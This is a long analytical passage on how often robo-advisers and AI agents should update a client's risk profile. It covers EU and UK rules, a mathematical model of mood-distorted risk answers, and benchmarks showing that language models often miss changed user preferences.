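The suitability guidelines of ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, cover robo-advice and deal more directly with clients who don't respond. A firm with a continuing relationship should have procedures that set out which information to update, how and how often, and what the firm will do if the client doesn't provide it. The frequency can depend on the client's risk profile, and an event such as reaching retirement age can prompt an update. ESMA lets the firm choose how to respond to missing information but expects it to decide in advance.

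ESMA also wants firms to guard against the opposite problem, encouraging a client to revise her profile so that an unsuitable product appears to suit her. A good updating process therefore has to distinguish a real change in the client from a change only in her answers. Wealthfront used to limit clients to one new risk score a month, a crude attempt at something similar. The limit would have slowed down a client chasing the market, but also one whose circumstances had changed twice in a month.

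The best figures on missed reviews come from Britain. In February 2024 the FCA asked 22 of the largest financial advice firms for data on the previous seven years, and published the results in *Ongoing financial advice services* (2025). Firms had delivered about 83 percent of the suitability reviews they had promised. In another 15 percent of cases the client declined the review or did not respond, and in fewer than 2 percent the firm made no attempt to deliver it.

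The firms supplied the data themselves, and some could not produce it for every year. The FCA also warned that the sample was not representative and that results differed between firms. Even so, clients who declined or did not respond accounted for more than seven times as many missed reviews as firms that did not try to carry them out. A rule that only requires firms to ask clients would have done little for that 15 percent.

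The 15 percent combines clients who declined a review with clients who didn't respond. Those who declined at least made a decision, but those who didn't respond may have moved house, fallen ill or died. The figure also doesn't show how the missed reviews were spread across clients. Most profiles would still be reasonably current if every client skipped about one review in seven, but if the same clients skipped every review, their advisers would have worked from the same answers for seven years.

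The FCA said that firms would probably owe compensation if they had not tried to reach the client, and that compensation was less likely if they had made reasonable and proportionate efforts to do so. It also said that if a client persistently fails to engage, the firm should consider whether a continuing service is in her best interest. One of its examples of good practice was to stop collecting fees from clients who had not engaged for some time. This policy gives firms a financial reason to care when clients stop responding, because continuing services bring in about 80 percent of what British advisers earn from client charges.

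### Britain moves away from the annual review

When it published those figures, the FCA promised to look again at its rules. In March 2026 it proposed in *CP26/10* to replace the annual suitability review with periodic reviews based on clients' needs, and to clarify how firms should support clients who have stopped engaging. CFA UK (2026), a professional body for people who work in investment, supported flexible timing. It asked what would trigger a review and what firms should do about disengaged clients, and it objected to firms reducing the service without adjusting their fees.

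The FCA published its final rules, *PS26/27*, on December 2, 2026, and the changes take effect in June 2027. In their *Joint Statement on Limited Scope and Ongoing Advice*, the FCA and the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles customers' complaints, say firms should use their judgement about how often to review suitability, taking account of the client's needs, characteristics and objectives. If a client complains, the Ombudsman will consider how the firm has shown that it took these into account.

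Britain is therefore moving from a fixed review schedule to something close to the SEC's standard. There is a good case for this, because a 30-year-old with one index fund and a steady job needs less frequent attention than a 79-year-old living on her savings. But reviews cost firms money, so a firm that can choose the interval has a reason to choose a long one. The Ombudsman's approach partly guards against this, since a firm that picked three years for everybody would have trouble showing that it had thought about any particular client.

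Professional Adviser's *FCA launches limited scope advice framework* (2026) reports that the new framework also allows firms to advise on a specific need without assessing the client's whole financial position. Under the FCA and Financial Ombudsman Service statement, the firm has to consider which information is relevant to its advice. If the same principle applied to updating, a firm would have to keep current only the facts its advice depends on.

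### Ruth's divorce

Suppose Ruth's divorce becomes final in March, when she is 45 and her account has grown to $90,000. In April she withdraws $30,000 towards her former husband's share of the house. The remaining $60,000 is still 90 percent in stocks and is now her only reserve. If she lost her job, she would need $45,000 to live on for a year.

She can therefore afford to lose $15,000, or 25 percent of the account. If the firm plans for a crash that halves stock prices, as in the earlier example of the man saving for a house, her capacity limits her to 50 percent in stocks. In such a crash, her actual portfolio would fall to $33,000, which would support her for less than nine months.

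Under the SEC's standard, the firm has to decide what Ruth's April withdrawal means. It doesn't know about the divorce, but it does know that she took out a third of a retirement account 21 years before she plans to retire, which fits badly with the purpose she stated. A careful firm would ask her about it that month. It is less certain that the law requires this, because the SEC's examples involve a retirement or a change in marital status that the adviser already knows about, while Ruth's withdrawal only suggests that something has changed.

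A yearly check-in that falls in January would reach her about nine months after the withdrawal. If changes are equally likely at any time, the average wait is half the interval, which is six months for yearly check-ins and 18 months for check-ins every three years. The right interval depends on both this delay and the burden each question puts on the client.

The check-in also has to include the right questions. Rule 3a-4 refers to changes in the client's "financial situation or investment objectives". Ruth still intends to retire at 66, so if the only question is whether her goals have changed, she can truthfully answer no. A form that listed divorce, a new mortgage and the loss of a second income would be better at catching changes in her financial situation.

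If the firm only has to send a notice, the client's next quarterly statement includes the usual sentence asking her to report changes. She is busy with lawyers and a mortgage lender, so she files the statement with the others. The firm has met the notice requirement, but her portfolio stays at 90 percent stocks.

### What an AI agent would have to keep track of

An AI agent that managed Ruth's money under these duties would need a date on each fact it holds, a list of trigger events, an expiry date for each assumption and a rule for what to do when she doesn't reply. Part of its file when she is 45 might look like this, though the intervals are only illustrative.

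| What the agent has on file | Last confirmed | When to ask again | If she does not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her household has two incomes | At 44 | After a year, or after a large withdrawal or a change of address | Assume one income in any new decision |
| She would hold on in a crash | At 30 | After any large fall in the market | Add no further risk |
| She will retire at 66 | At 44 | Every year | Keep the date for now, and ask again well before 66 |
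| She has no religious restrictions | At 30 | Every few years | Carry on, and include the question in the next message |

The dates matter because a stored statement such as "Ruth is married" looks the same after 15 years as on the first day. The agent should also record whether each entry came from Ruth or from its own inference. A statement from Ruth deserves more weight than an inference from her spending, at least while the statement is recent.

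An agent that reads Ruth's email may learn about a trigger event, such as her divorce, before anyone files for it. If the standard depends on what the agent is aware of, it would have to ask her about changes sooner and more often. A provider might give its agent less access in order to have fewer duties. Some users would prefer that anyway, but others would want their agent to notice such events.

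The agent should normally ask the client about what it notices before changing the portfolio. A $30,000 withdrawal could also pay for a new roof. The agent could ask whether her plans for the money had changed without saying it suspected a divorce. In the experiment by Bakshi and colleagues, one clarifying question removed most of the unwanted swing in the models' advice, which suggests that asking is worth the interruption.

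Expiry dates would schedule the review of each fact separately. A client's date of birth would never expire, while her income might expire after a year. When a fact expires, the agent can keep it on file but should stop assuming it is still true. When the client gives a new answer, the agent also has to act on it. In 1997 the SEC considered explicitly requiring firms to pass a client's answers on to the person managing her portfolio. It decided against this because a manager without the answers could hardly be managing the account on the basis of them. The point is less obvious with AI models, since a model can have a new fact in its records and still act on the old one.

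The hardest part is deciding what the agent should do when the client doesn't respond, because no option is neutral. If the agent keeps Ruth's portfolio at 90/10, it is acting on an answer she gave at 30, and after a crash it will sell bonds to buy her more stocks. If it moves her to 50/50 when she would have wanted to stay at 90/10, she loses expected growth. When stocks are expected to return 5 percentage points a year more than bonds, holding 40 points less in stocks loses her an expected 2 percent of the account a year, or $1,200 on $60,000. Selling stocks may also create a tax bill.

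A workable rule for a client who stops responding would probably have stages. The agent would first try other ways of reaching her, as firms are expected to do under Rule 3a-4. It would then continue routine actions that are easy to reverse, but take on no new risk or commitments. After a long silence, the provider would stop charging her and hand the matter to a person.

Agents with wider powers would need a separate rule for each power, setting what to do when the client doesn't respond. An agent that stops paying Ruth's mortgage because she missed a questionnaire does her serious harm, while one that declines to renew her three-year phone contract does her very little. She should choose these defaults herself when she first delegates, and confirm them whenever she answers a questionnaire, because the agent won't be able to ask her when it needs them.

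## How often to ask the client

The legal intervals for updating a client's profile are all round numbers, from three months to three years. Capponi and colleagues built a mathematical model in which a robo-adviser can calculate the interval instead. The adviser has to balance two kinds of error. It manages the client's money on old answers if it seldom asks about her attitude to risk, but if it asks often, it invests according to her reaction to recent market moves.

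### What the client wants and what she reports

The model runs in monthly steps. The client's true risk aversion, γ, is the product of three factors:

γ = *A* × *E* × *P*

*A* changes with her age and usually rises. *E* depends on whether the economy is growing or in recession. *P* stands for her private circumstances, which the adviser can't observe. Each month there is a probability *p* that a shock, such as a change of income, multiplies *P* by e^(*sW* − *s*²/2), where *W* is a random draw from the standard bell curve and *s* sets the size of the shocks. The term −*s*²/2 keeps the average multiplier at 1, so shocks don't change the expected value of *P*.

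When the adviser asks, the client reports a distorted figure, ξ:

ξ = γ × e^(−β*m*)

The variable *m* is the average amount by which the market's monthly return has exceeded its expected value since the adviser last asked the client, and β is how strongly the client reacts to *m*. After poor returns, *m* is negative and she reports more risk aversion than she really has.

Suppose her true γ is 2 and her β is 4, and the market returns 20 percentage points less than expected in one month but performs as expected in every other month. If the adviser asks every month, she reports 4.5 after the bad month. On the figures used earlier for Markowitz's formula, that would cut her share in stocks from 77 to 35 percent. If the adviser asks once a quarter, the bad month counts for only a third of the average, so she reports 2.6 and holds 59 percent in stocks. If it asks once a year, she reports 2.1 and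 holds 72 percent.

Between questions, the adviser keeps the client's last answer and adjusts it for her age and the economy. Its working estimate, *g*, is ξ multiplied by the changes in *A* and *E* since she gave that answer.

### The formula

Capponi and colleagues judge an interval by how far the adviser's estimate is from the truth on average:

*R* = expected average, over *T* months, of |1/*g* − 1/γ| ÷ (1/γ)

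*T* is the length of the investment, 36 months in their example. They compare 1/*g* with 1/γ because the share of the money in stocks is roughly proportional to one over risk aversion. An *R* of 0.10 means her stock share is typically off by a tenth, for example 54 or 66 percent when 60 would suit her. They call *R* a measure of personalization, and a lower *R* means better personalization.

*R* is awkward to work with directly, so their Proposition 5.1 gives an approximation. Write φ for the number of months between questions and σ₀ for the monthly volatility of the market. Then

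*R* ≈ √(2/π) × [(1 − *q*) × βσ₀/√φ + *q* × √(β²σ₀²/φ + *s*²)], where *q* = *p*(φ − 1)/2

The quantity *q* is roughly the chance that a private shock has hit the client since the last question, averaged over the interval. If no shock has hit, the only error comes from her mood and has a typical size of βσ₀/√φ, which shrinks as φ grows because good and bad months cancel out. If a shock has hit, the error includes both her mood and the shock, and the second square root combines them. The factor √(2/π), about 0.80, converts a standard deviation into an average distance from zero.

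The adviser should ask a client with no mood distortion (β = 0) every month, since the model has no penalty for asking. If a client never has private shocks (*p* = 0), the adviser should not ask again after the first questionnaire. Every other client has a single best interval, which is longer than a month whenever *ps*, the rate at which private circumstances change, is smaller than βσ₀, the size of the monthly mood.

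### A worked example

Suppose β is 4 and annual volatility is 20 percent, so σ₀ = 0.20/√12 = 0.0577. Suppose also that *p* is 0.05, or one shock every 20 months on average, and that *s* is 0.64, which means a single shock changes risk aversion by about half on average. Then *ps* is 0.032, far below the βσ₀ of 0.231, so monthly questions are far too frequent.

| Months between questions | Typical mood error (βσ₀/√φ) | Chance of an unreported shock (*q*) | Approximate *R* |
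|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.231 | 0% | 0.184 |
| 3 | 0.133 | 5% | 0.127 |
| 4 | 0.115 | 7.5% | 0.124 |
| 6 | 0.094 | 12.5% | 0.130 |
| 12 | 0.067 | 27.5% | 0.180 |

Asking the client every four months is best, but any interval from three to six months is almost as good. For a client who should have 60 percent in stocks, the typical error is about 7 percentage points with questions every four months and about 11 with questions every month or every year.

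The approximation overstates the error at long intervals because it uses the average number of shocks since the last question as the probability of a shock, which is reasonable only while that number is small. At 12 months, the formula gives an *R* of 0.180, while the exact value is about 0.167. At 36 months, the longest of the legal intervals, it gives a *q* of 87.5 percent and an error of 0.45, while the exact values are about 53 percent and 0.34. Beyond 41 months, it gives a *q* above 1, which is impossible for a probability.

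Capponi and colleagues prove that the best interval lengthens when β or σ₀ rises and shortens when *p* or *s* rises. Halving or doubling one parameter at a time in this example shows roughly how large these effects are.

| Parameter | Best interval if halved | Best interval if doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction to the market, β | 3 months | 7 months |
| Market volatility, σ₀ | 3 months | 7 months |
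| Shock probability, *p* | 6 months | 3 months |
| Shock size, *s* | 7 months | 3 months |

The first two rows match because β and σ₀ enter the formula only as a product. Liang, Strub and Wang (2023), in *Predictable Forward Performance Processes*, also conclude that a robo-adviser should make contact less often in volatile markets, although their client always reports her preferences accurately. In their model, both the ideal portfolio and the actual one hold less stock when markets are volatile, so the gap between them is smaller. The two models lead to less frequent contact in volatile markets for unrelated reasons, which makes that result a little more believable.

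The four-month figure is less reliable because the parameters behind it are illustrative. Capponi and colleagues only sketch how a firm might estimate them from the trading records of people who manage their own accounts.

### What the result depends on

Waiting helps because the client's mood gives equal weight to every month since the last question, so a crash in December counts for only a twelfth of her answer to a yearly questionnaire. Real clients may well care most about the latest month. If the client's mood depended on that month alone, it would distort her answer equally whatever the interval, and the adviser would do best to ask every month. I know of no reason to think that a yearly questionnaire arriving a week after a crash would get a calm answer.

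The adviser also does not correct for the mood. It knows what the market has done, so if it knew β too, it could multiply her answer by e^(β*m*) and recover her true γ however often it asked. A firm would never know β exactly for one client, but removing even half the distortion would lower the smallest achievable *R* from 0.124 to 0.076. Capponi and colleagues partly explain the omission by suggesting that the distortion may represent a client who overrides the adviser's proposal, in which case correcting for it means refusing to do what she asked.

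Combining several answers doesn't remove the trade-off between mood error and delay. An adviser that asks every month and averages the last three answers has about the same mood error as one that asks every quarter. It also reacts about as slowly to a real change, because the new answer at first gets only a third of the weight. To reduce both the error and the delay, the adviser needs to know why the answer changed.

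The model assumes that private shocks and market returns are independent. In reality, people lose their jobs in recessions, and stocks often fall at the same time. A client who wants to sell after a crash is therefore more likely to have a good reason than the model implies.

### Limits on changing a risk score

Capponi and colleagues cite Wealthfront's monthly limit on risk-score changes as support for their result. The limit comes from *The Right and Wrong Reasons to Change Your Risk Tolerance* (2014), a post by Wealthfront's co-founder, Andy Rachleff. In the post's data, clients raised their scores more often when the S&P 500 did well and lowered them more often when it did badly. The pattern was statistically significant, but only a small minority of clients behaved this way.

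It is unclear whether Wealthfront still enforces the limit. Its guidance of March 2026 discourages frequent changes but mentions no monthly cap. Its *How do I change my risk level for my Automated Investing Account* doesn't mention one either, and directs clients to a plus and a minus button. For college savings accounts, however, Wealthfront will not process a third change in the same calendar year, according to its *What are the potential risks associated with having my portfolio managed*.

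The monthly limit is weak evidence for the model. It shows that one firm worried about mood, but it restricts changes that clients start themselves, so it is little help in deciding how often a firm should ask. Wealthfront (2025) asks on a different schedule, committing in its client documents to email clients every quarter to find out whether their finances or objectives have changed, as part of meeting Rule 3a-4.

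The firm's advice on the reasons for changing a risk score is more useful than its limit. The 2026 guidance supports a change after a big shift in expenses, income or liquid wealth, but not in response to market performance. It also tells clients to update their income and wealth every year. *Changing Your Risk Level*, from Stash, another American investment app, similarly tells clients to update their profile when their finances have really changed, not in moments of "short-term market optimism, fear, or curiosity".

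In the model's terms, income and savings have a β close to zero, since a falling market doesn't change what a client earns. A firm can ask about them often, and the only drawback is that this tries the client's patience. Her feelings about risk have a high β, so the firm should ask about those less often and, if possible, when markets are calm.

### Do attitudes to risk hold still?

The model assumes that the client has a true γ that stays constant as their mood changes. The 2008 financial crisis provides a test of this assumption, because researchers happened to have questioned some investors shortly beforehand.

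*Time Varying Risk Aversion* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2017) compares how 666 clients of an Italian bank answered the same questions about risk in the summer of 2007 and in June 2009. The share who wanted no financial risk at all rose from 16 to 43 percent. Clients also faced a hypothetical choice between a sure sum and an even chance of winning €10,000, worth €5,000 on average. They would typically give up about €1,000 of that average to avoid the gamble in 2007, and about €2,500 in 2009. Clients whose risk aversion had risen were four times as likely as the others to have sold their stocks at the worst point of the crisis.

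Lost money explains only part of this. Clients with very large losses changed more on the gamble question, but clients who had lost nothing also became much more cautious. So did retired people on public pensions and state employees with secure jobs, whose incomes were hardly at risk. Guiso and colleagues think fear is the most likely cause. To test whether fear alone could have this effect, they showed some students five minutes of a gruesome horror film. Those students would give up 27 percent more than the others to avoid a gamble, and the whole effect came from those who dislike horror films.

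The evidence is mixed. In a survey by Weber and others that began in September 2008, online brokerage customers in England took less risk as the crisis went on, but their stated attitudes to risk didn't change. Guiso and colleagues suspect that the survey started too late, when people were already frightened. They also cite a panel of 20,000 Germans whose attitudes to risk in different areas of life correlated at about 0.5, which suggests a lasting trait beneath the fluctuations.

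The date of the second Italian survey poses a difficulty for the model. By June 2009 the worst of the panic was months in the past and stock markets had begun to recover, yet clients were still far more cautious than in 2007. A firm that waited four months for the mood to pass would have found clients still fearful. Fear that lasts long enough becomes hard to distinguish from a change in the person, and how much weight to give it is partly an ethical question.

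### Going against the client in a recession

Capponi and colleagues also ask whether the adviser should do what the client wants. In their model, as in historical data, stocks offer a better return for their risk in recessions, when clients most want to hold less of them. They assume stocks return 6.6 percentage points a year more than the safe rate in good times and 13.7 points more in a recession, while volatility rises only from 15.5 to 17.3 percent.

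A simulation covers ten years for a client who holds 60 percent in stocks while the economy grows. In recessions, the adviser either lets her cut that share to 42 percent, keeps it at 60 percent, or raises it to 78 percent.

| Share in stocks during recessions | Average gain over ten years | Average yearly return | Loss in the worst 1 percent of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 74% | 5.3% | At least 11.7% |
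| 60% | 88% | 6.1% | At least 11.8% |
| 78% | 104% | 6.8% | At least 13.4% |

Over ten years, letting the client cut her stocks lowers her average gain by 14 points and barely improves the worst outcomes. The paper also finds that the Sharpe ratio, which is the return above the safe rate divided by volatility, falls more when she cuts her stock share than it rises when she increases it by the same amount. It recommends a compromise in which the adviser encourages her to keep the same mix throughout and shows her figures like these.

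This is sound advice for a nervous client, but using it to overrule her has a serious problem. In this model, risk aversion that rises in a recession is part of the client's true γ, so an adviser that keeps her at 60 percent is going against what she wants. If she wants 42 percent, 60 is 43 percent too much, a larger error than any caused by the interval between questions in the example above. The table also leaves out the distress of holding on and the chance that she closes the account at the bottom of the market. Capponi and colleagues recognize the second danger, citing research that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

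American law supports the same conclusion, since the SEC's test covers willingness to take a risk as well as ability. Some firms' software lets clients take less risk than recommended but not more, as Revolut's *Change my portfolio and risk level in Robo-Advisor account* explains. This keeps clients from exceeding the recommended risk during a boom but doesn't stop them from selling in a crash.

### Ruth in the crash

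Suppose that at 38 Ruth has $40,000 in her account, 90 percent of it in stocks. Stocks fall 35 percent, the account drops to $27,400, and she opens the app and chooses the most cautious portfolio.

The firm can't tell from the tap why she pressed the button. She may simply be frightened, with her job safe and retirement still 28 years away. In the model's terms, her γ is then unchanged and *m* accounts for the tap. Or she may have lost her job in the recession that sank the market, and expect to need $20,000 from the account over the next year. She can then afford to lose only $7,400, or 27 percent, which limits her to 54 percent in stocks under the rule used earlier.

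A fixed schedule can't distinguish between the two cases. If the firm asks the client every four months and ignores her in between, she waits two months on average after losing her job before the firm asks again. A limit on changes would treat her the same way in both cases, and so would a correction for the market's fall.

Wrongly refusing Ruth's request could cost her more than wrongly granting it. Suppose the firm decides that she is panicking and keeps her at 90 percent in stocks, when she has actually lost her job. If stocks halve again, she has about $15,100 left, which is $4,900 less than she needs to live on. Now suppose the firm moves her to 54 percent when she was only frightened. Even with the simulation's generous recession returns, she gives up about $1,350 of expected gain over a year. If the firm can't find out whether she has lost her job or is only frightened, it should lean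 towards doing what she asks.

When a client uses the app after a market fall, the firm can ask her whether her income, savings or plans have changed, or whether the fall itself is worrying her. If she has lost her job, the firm should act the same day.

If she is frightened, the firm has still learned something, because this is the first real test of the answer she gave at age 30. Bakshi and colleagues estimate that a changed answer should count for about a third of its face value. On that basis, if her new answer calls for 30 percent in stocks, the firm could propose 70 percent for now, show her what selling has cost past investors, and ask again in a few months. If she gives the same answer when the market is calm, the firm should make the rest of the change. She should be able to insist on the full change at once, since it is her money.

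### Asking when something happens

An adviser can use events to decide when to ask. In the worked example, a private shock occurs once every 20 months, so an adviser that asks every month gets about 19 answers that reflect only the client's mood for each one that reflects a real change. If the adviser instead learned of every private shock as it happened and asked only then, it would contact the client far less often than every four months, and *R* would fall to about 0.06, half its value under the best fixed interval.

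No adviser would detect every shock. If it detected half of them and never asked at any other time, *R* would rise to about 0.35 in the long run, because the missed shocks would accumulate. An adviser that relies on triggers therefore still needs to ask routine questions on a schedule. Detecting half the shocks halves the rate of undetected ones, so the best interval between routine questions lengthens from four months to about six.

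Capponi and colleagues warn that contacting clients in response to market conditions would make the distortion worse, because clients would then be at their most exuberant or most pessimistic. During a crash, it makes sense to ask Ruth whether she still has her job, but not how she feels about risk in general. A large withdrawal or a halt in her monthly deposits is a better trigger, because it is more likely to come from a change in her own life.

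### Check-ins for an AI agent

A robo-adviser has to decide when to start a conversation, but an AI agent that talks to its user every day is already near or beyond the monthly end of the table. For such an agent, acting on a passing mood is probably a bigger danger than hearing from its user too rarely. A user might say after a delayed flight that she never wants to fly again, and an agent that took this as a standing instruction would book her on trains for years.

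The agent can treat a request for today differently from a standing instruction. If Ruth asks for a train today, the agent should book one. Before it changes how she travels from then on, it should ask her, preferably a few weeks after the bad flight.

A general agent will also have a harder time than a robo-adviser recognizing a mood. Market returns are public, so a robo-adviser can see what may be distorting a client's answer. A general agent often can't see the bad night's sleep or the quarrel behind a remark, so it must rely more on asking for the reason.

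Questions also burden the client, which Capponi and colleagues leave out. Liang and colleagues include a cost for each update in a second model, where a human expert periodically updates an automated trading system, and they find that the best interval between updates grows with that cost. A user who gets a question every day will start approving whatever the agent suggests, and then her answers carry less information than silence would. An agent should save its scheduled questions for important decisions that are hard to reverse, and time its other check-ins to events in the user's life.

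## Whether AI models notice that a user has changed

An AI agent that talks to its user every day will often learn about a change in her life without asking. It then has to work out how the change affects what it does for her. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) calls it a belief-update failure when a model keeps answering based on a preference the user no longer has.

The November 2026 version of their benchmark tests for this failure with 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 simulated users. Each user has a six-month history of conversations with an AI assistant, averaging about 4,300 turns, or roughly as much text as a 400-page book.

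### The old preference as a trap

A program sets what each simulated user wants and when that changes, and language models then write conversations to match. Most simulated life events change no preferences, but about 15 percent change two to five related ones. After such an event, a short conversation mentions it without stating the new preferences, though later conversations sometimes do. Because the program sets each change, Li and colleagues know the right answer to each question, which they could not learn from real chat logs.

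One simulated user, Mei Ling Chen, runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. After a breakup in September, she tells the assistant that stories and imagery comfort her. That autumn her restaurant has a fire and she wins a national heritage award. By November the program has changed her preference to step-by-step plans. In December she is nervous about a radio debate and asks for "a confidence jolt". The model must choose among five replies, all of which suit the occasion. The correct reply gives her three steps, and the trap reply tells her a story.

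A model that remembers the September conversation perfectly but ignores everything since will pick the user's old preference, which is one of the four wrong answers. This lets the test distinguish failing to update from forgetting. If a model's mistakes were spread evenly over the four wrong answers, 25 percent of them would be the old preference.

### What the models chose

Li and colleagues tested 25 models: eight from OpenAI (including GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5), nine Gemini models up to 3.1 Pro, and eight Claude models up to Opus 4.5. All 25 did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, and all 25 chose the outdated answer more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score, 52.8 percent. Ten models scored below the 20 percent expected from guessing.

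The scores are this low partly because of how Li and colleagues chose the questions. They gave each question to five models without the full history and kept it only if all five got it wrong. This removed questions that a model could answer from the wording alone, but it also discarded more than 90 percent of the candidates and left a very hard set. When they required only three of the five models to fail, the average score rose by about 12 points and the best score was 73.7 percent. Opus 4.5's score of 52.8 percent is therefore not an estimate of how often it would answer correctly about an ordinary user.

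The average effect is also small. The old preference accounted for 29.2 percent of mistakes, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance. Accuracy was 25.1 percent on changed preferences and 27.9 percent on unchanged ones. Three models wrote the questions, and nearly all of the excess comes from those written by OpenAI's o3, where the old preference accounted for 38.2 percent of mistakes. On the other two models' questions, it accounted for 25.7 and 24.6 percent, close to chance.

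A smaller experiment on 200 questions gives stronger evidence. It used GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which are newer than any of the 25 models.

| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The relevant conversations, plus one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations cut the typical input from 117,000 tokens to 5,300 but didn't help either model, so the length of the history was not the main obstacle. The sentence stating the change raised the scores by 22 and 11 points, while an irrelevant sentence in the same place made no clear difference. Both models could use the new preference much more often when the user stated it than when they had to infer it. People can usually infer it from the old preference and the user's side of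 the conversation about the life event. Given only that information, a majority of three annotators picked the intended new preference for 52 of 60 questions.

The simulation differs greatly from Ruth's situation. It covers six months, while she will hold her account for 52 years. About three-quarters of the conversations involve emotional support, storytelling or romance, so the test provides little direct evidence about money. Each event also has one correct implication, while a real divorce might make one person more cautious and another less. The model has to pick one of five replies and can't ask the user what she wants now, as a good adviser often would.

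### How often real preferences move

To make the simulated changes realistic, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. In each of seven surveys, participants described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and used a seven-point scale to rate six of their preferences that it might affect. Two weeks later, they rated the same six again.

Large changes, defined as moves of at least three points in two to five of the six ratings, followed 17.5 percent of the 470 events that took place and had complete ratings. The share rises to 45.7 percent with a threshold of two points and falls to 6.6 percent with a threshold of four.

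These were planned experiences, and people may react differently to a divorce or an illness. Nearly all the participants were under 40, and 87 percent worked in data annotation or AI training. The estimate also doesn't correct for the ordinary inconsistency of survey answers, which the household survey of risk attitudes showed can be considerable. Even so, an agent that assumed a cluster of new preferences after every event in its user's life would usually be wrong.

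### What memory systems do with a change

Developers often treat long-term personalization as a memory problem and give the model a store of selected passages or notes instead of the whole history. On HorizonBench questions about preferences that had changed, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52 percent with the whole history and between 40 and 43 percent with ten selected turns. Most of the selection methods look for passages that resemble the question, and a conversation about a life event such as a new job doesn't resemble a question about how to encourage someone. A keyword search found the conversation about the life event less often than a random draw would have.

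*DynamicMem* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems over a longer period. It simulated 15 months of activity for ten users across 16 apps, including email, shopping and fitness, and questioned each system every three months. The table shows how often four of the systems answered correctly about preferences that had just changed.

| Memory system | What it does with new information | At 6 months | At 15 months |
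|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG2 | Adds it as a separate fact | 88% | 63% |
| Basic retrieval | Adds it as a separate passage | 85% | 59% |
| SimpleMem | Combines it with related memories | 89% | 47% |
| A-Mem | Merges it into an existing note | 89% | 39% |

The systems that merge information did worst on changed preferences at 15 months, probably because merging makes it harder to tell the old preference from the new one. Yet A-Mem did best of the memory systems at 15 months on habits that had not changed, since each repetition of a habit reinforces what the system has already stored. The mechanism that helps a system keep facts that are still true therefore tends to stop it from replacing those that have changed, and no system did best at both.

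Merging can also hide a preference the user still holds. One simulated user preferred to learn from technical white papers, but this appeared in only one email. SimpleMem answered correctly for nine months, until accumulating records about workshops and cooking crowded out the email. A robo-adviser could lose a client's religious objection in the same way if the client mentioned it only once, years ago.

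Xie and colleagues trace more than 93 percent of failures to the evidence the memory system supplied, and the rest to the model that wrote the answer. They attribute a failure to the model only if the evidence it received clearly established the answer. In HorizonBench, the evidence often only implies the answer, so the finding that supplying all the relevant conversations didn't help doesn't necessarily conflict with theirs. An agent can fail either to find the evidence or to draw the right conclusion from it.

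In *HabitusMem*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to do both steps before the agent acts. They trained a small model to read the history and the current request, then write a short list of beliefs about the user. Each belief has a claim, the evidence for it, the situations it applies to, and a status. The status is "active", "superseded" if the user has changed her mind, or "retracted" if she has asked the assistant to stop using it. The agent receives only the beliefs that matter for the request.

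Lu and colleagues tested HabitusMem with two agents. One of them answered 53.7 percent of questions correctly on PersonaMem-v2, a test of personalized answers, compared with 48.9 percent using the next-best compact memory and 56.9 percent using the full history. On a test of tasks such as ordering deliveries, the same agent succeeded in all four attempts on 13.1 percent of tasks with HabitusMem, about the same as with the full history. Removing the evidence, scope and status labels lowered the PersonaMem-v2 score by only 1 to 2 points. Most of the gain seems to come from training the small model to select information relevant to the request, so the results are weak evidence that labelling a belief "superseded" solves the updating problem.

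A simpler method tracks preferences with averages. Sun, Zhang and Zeng (2025), in *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents*, score each turn of a conversation on tone, length, emotion, density of information and formality. For each of these, the system keeps an average over the last few turns, *S*, and a slower one, *L*, which it updates after every turn:

new *L* = β × old *L* + (1 − β) × latest score

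estimate = λ*S* + (1 − λ)*L*

Here β sets how slowly *L* moves, and λ sets how much weight recent turns get. A large gap between *S* and *L* signals a change. Suppose a user has long preferred short replies, scored 0.2, and switches to longer ones, scored 0.7. If the window is four turns and β is 0.9, then after four turns *S* is 0.7 and *L* is 0.37, a gap wide enough to notice.

Adding this method to A-Mem raised its score on questions about the timing of events from 17.6 to 23.2 out of 100 with one older model, though gains on simpler questions were often under a point. Both kinds of question test recall of past conversations. The direct test of a changed preference was a single five-turn dialogue, where human raters judged how well the replies fitted the user and gave 4.5 out of 5 with the method and 2.2 without it. Averages suit preferences that show up in every message, but a divorce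 that Ruth mentions once would barely change them.

### Ruth mentions her divorce

Suppose Ruth, who is 45, has an AI agent managing her savings. In April she asks it to send $30,000 to her lawyer, "now that the divorce is final". In July she asks it to invest her monthly deposit as usual. Her profile still lists two household incomes and a portfolio of 90 percent stocks, so the agent buys more stocks.

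*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 situations in which a user's circumstances had changed. In one, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg without referring to the commute. The researchers then asked the model whether the user still cycled, made a request that assumed the user did, and made an ordinary request for a commuting plan. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2 percent right overall. When a change in one part of a user's life had undermined a belief about another, it recognized the outdated belief 69 percent of the time if asked directly. In those cases, it gave a suitable answer to 55 percent of ordinary requests and only 14 percent of requests that assumed the old situation.

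Ruth's July request is difficult for the same reasons. The agent has to infer from the divorce that she has lost a second income, then work out how much she can now afford to lose. By saying "as usual", Ruth also assumes that the old plan still fits. So an agent might buy the stocks even if it could correctly say that she was divorced.

Memory systems can fail even when they have the old and new facts side by side. In a study by Chao and colleagues, a system called LightMem found the outdated entry in 60.5 percent of cases when new evidence arrived, but marked only 3.3 percent of those entries as needing an update.

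A duty to collect data wouldn't fix this failure, because Ruth has already given the firm the information that annual questionnaires and quarterly notices are meant to get. She has also reported a trigger event in her own words, so the firm is in a weaker legal position than a robo-adviser that saw only an unexplained withdrawal. The firm could argue that no employee read her message, but it would then be denying responsibility for the records of the agent it put in charge of her account.

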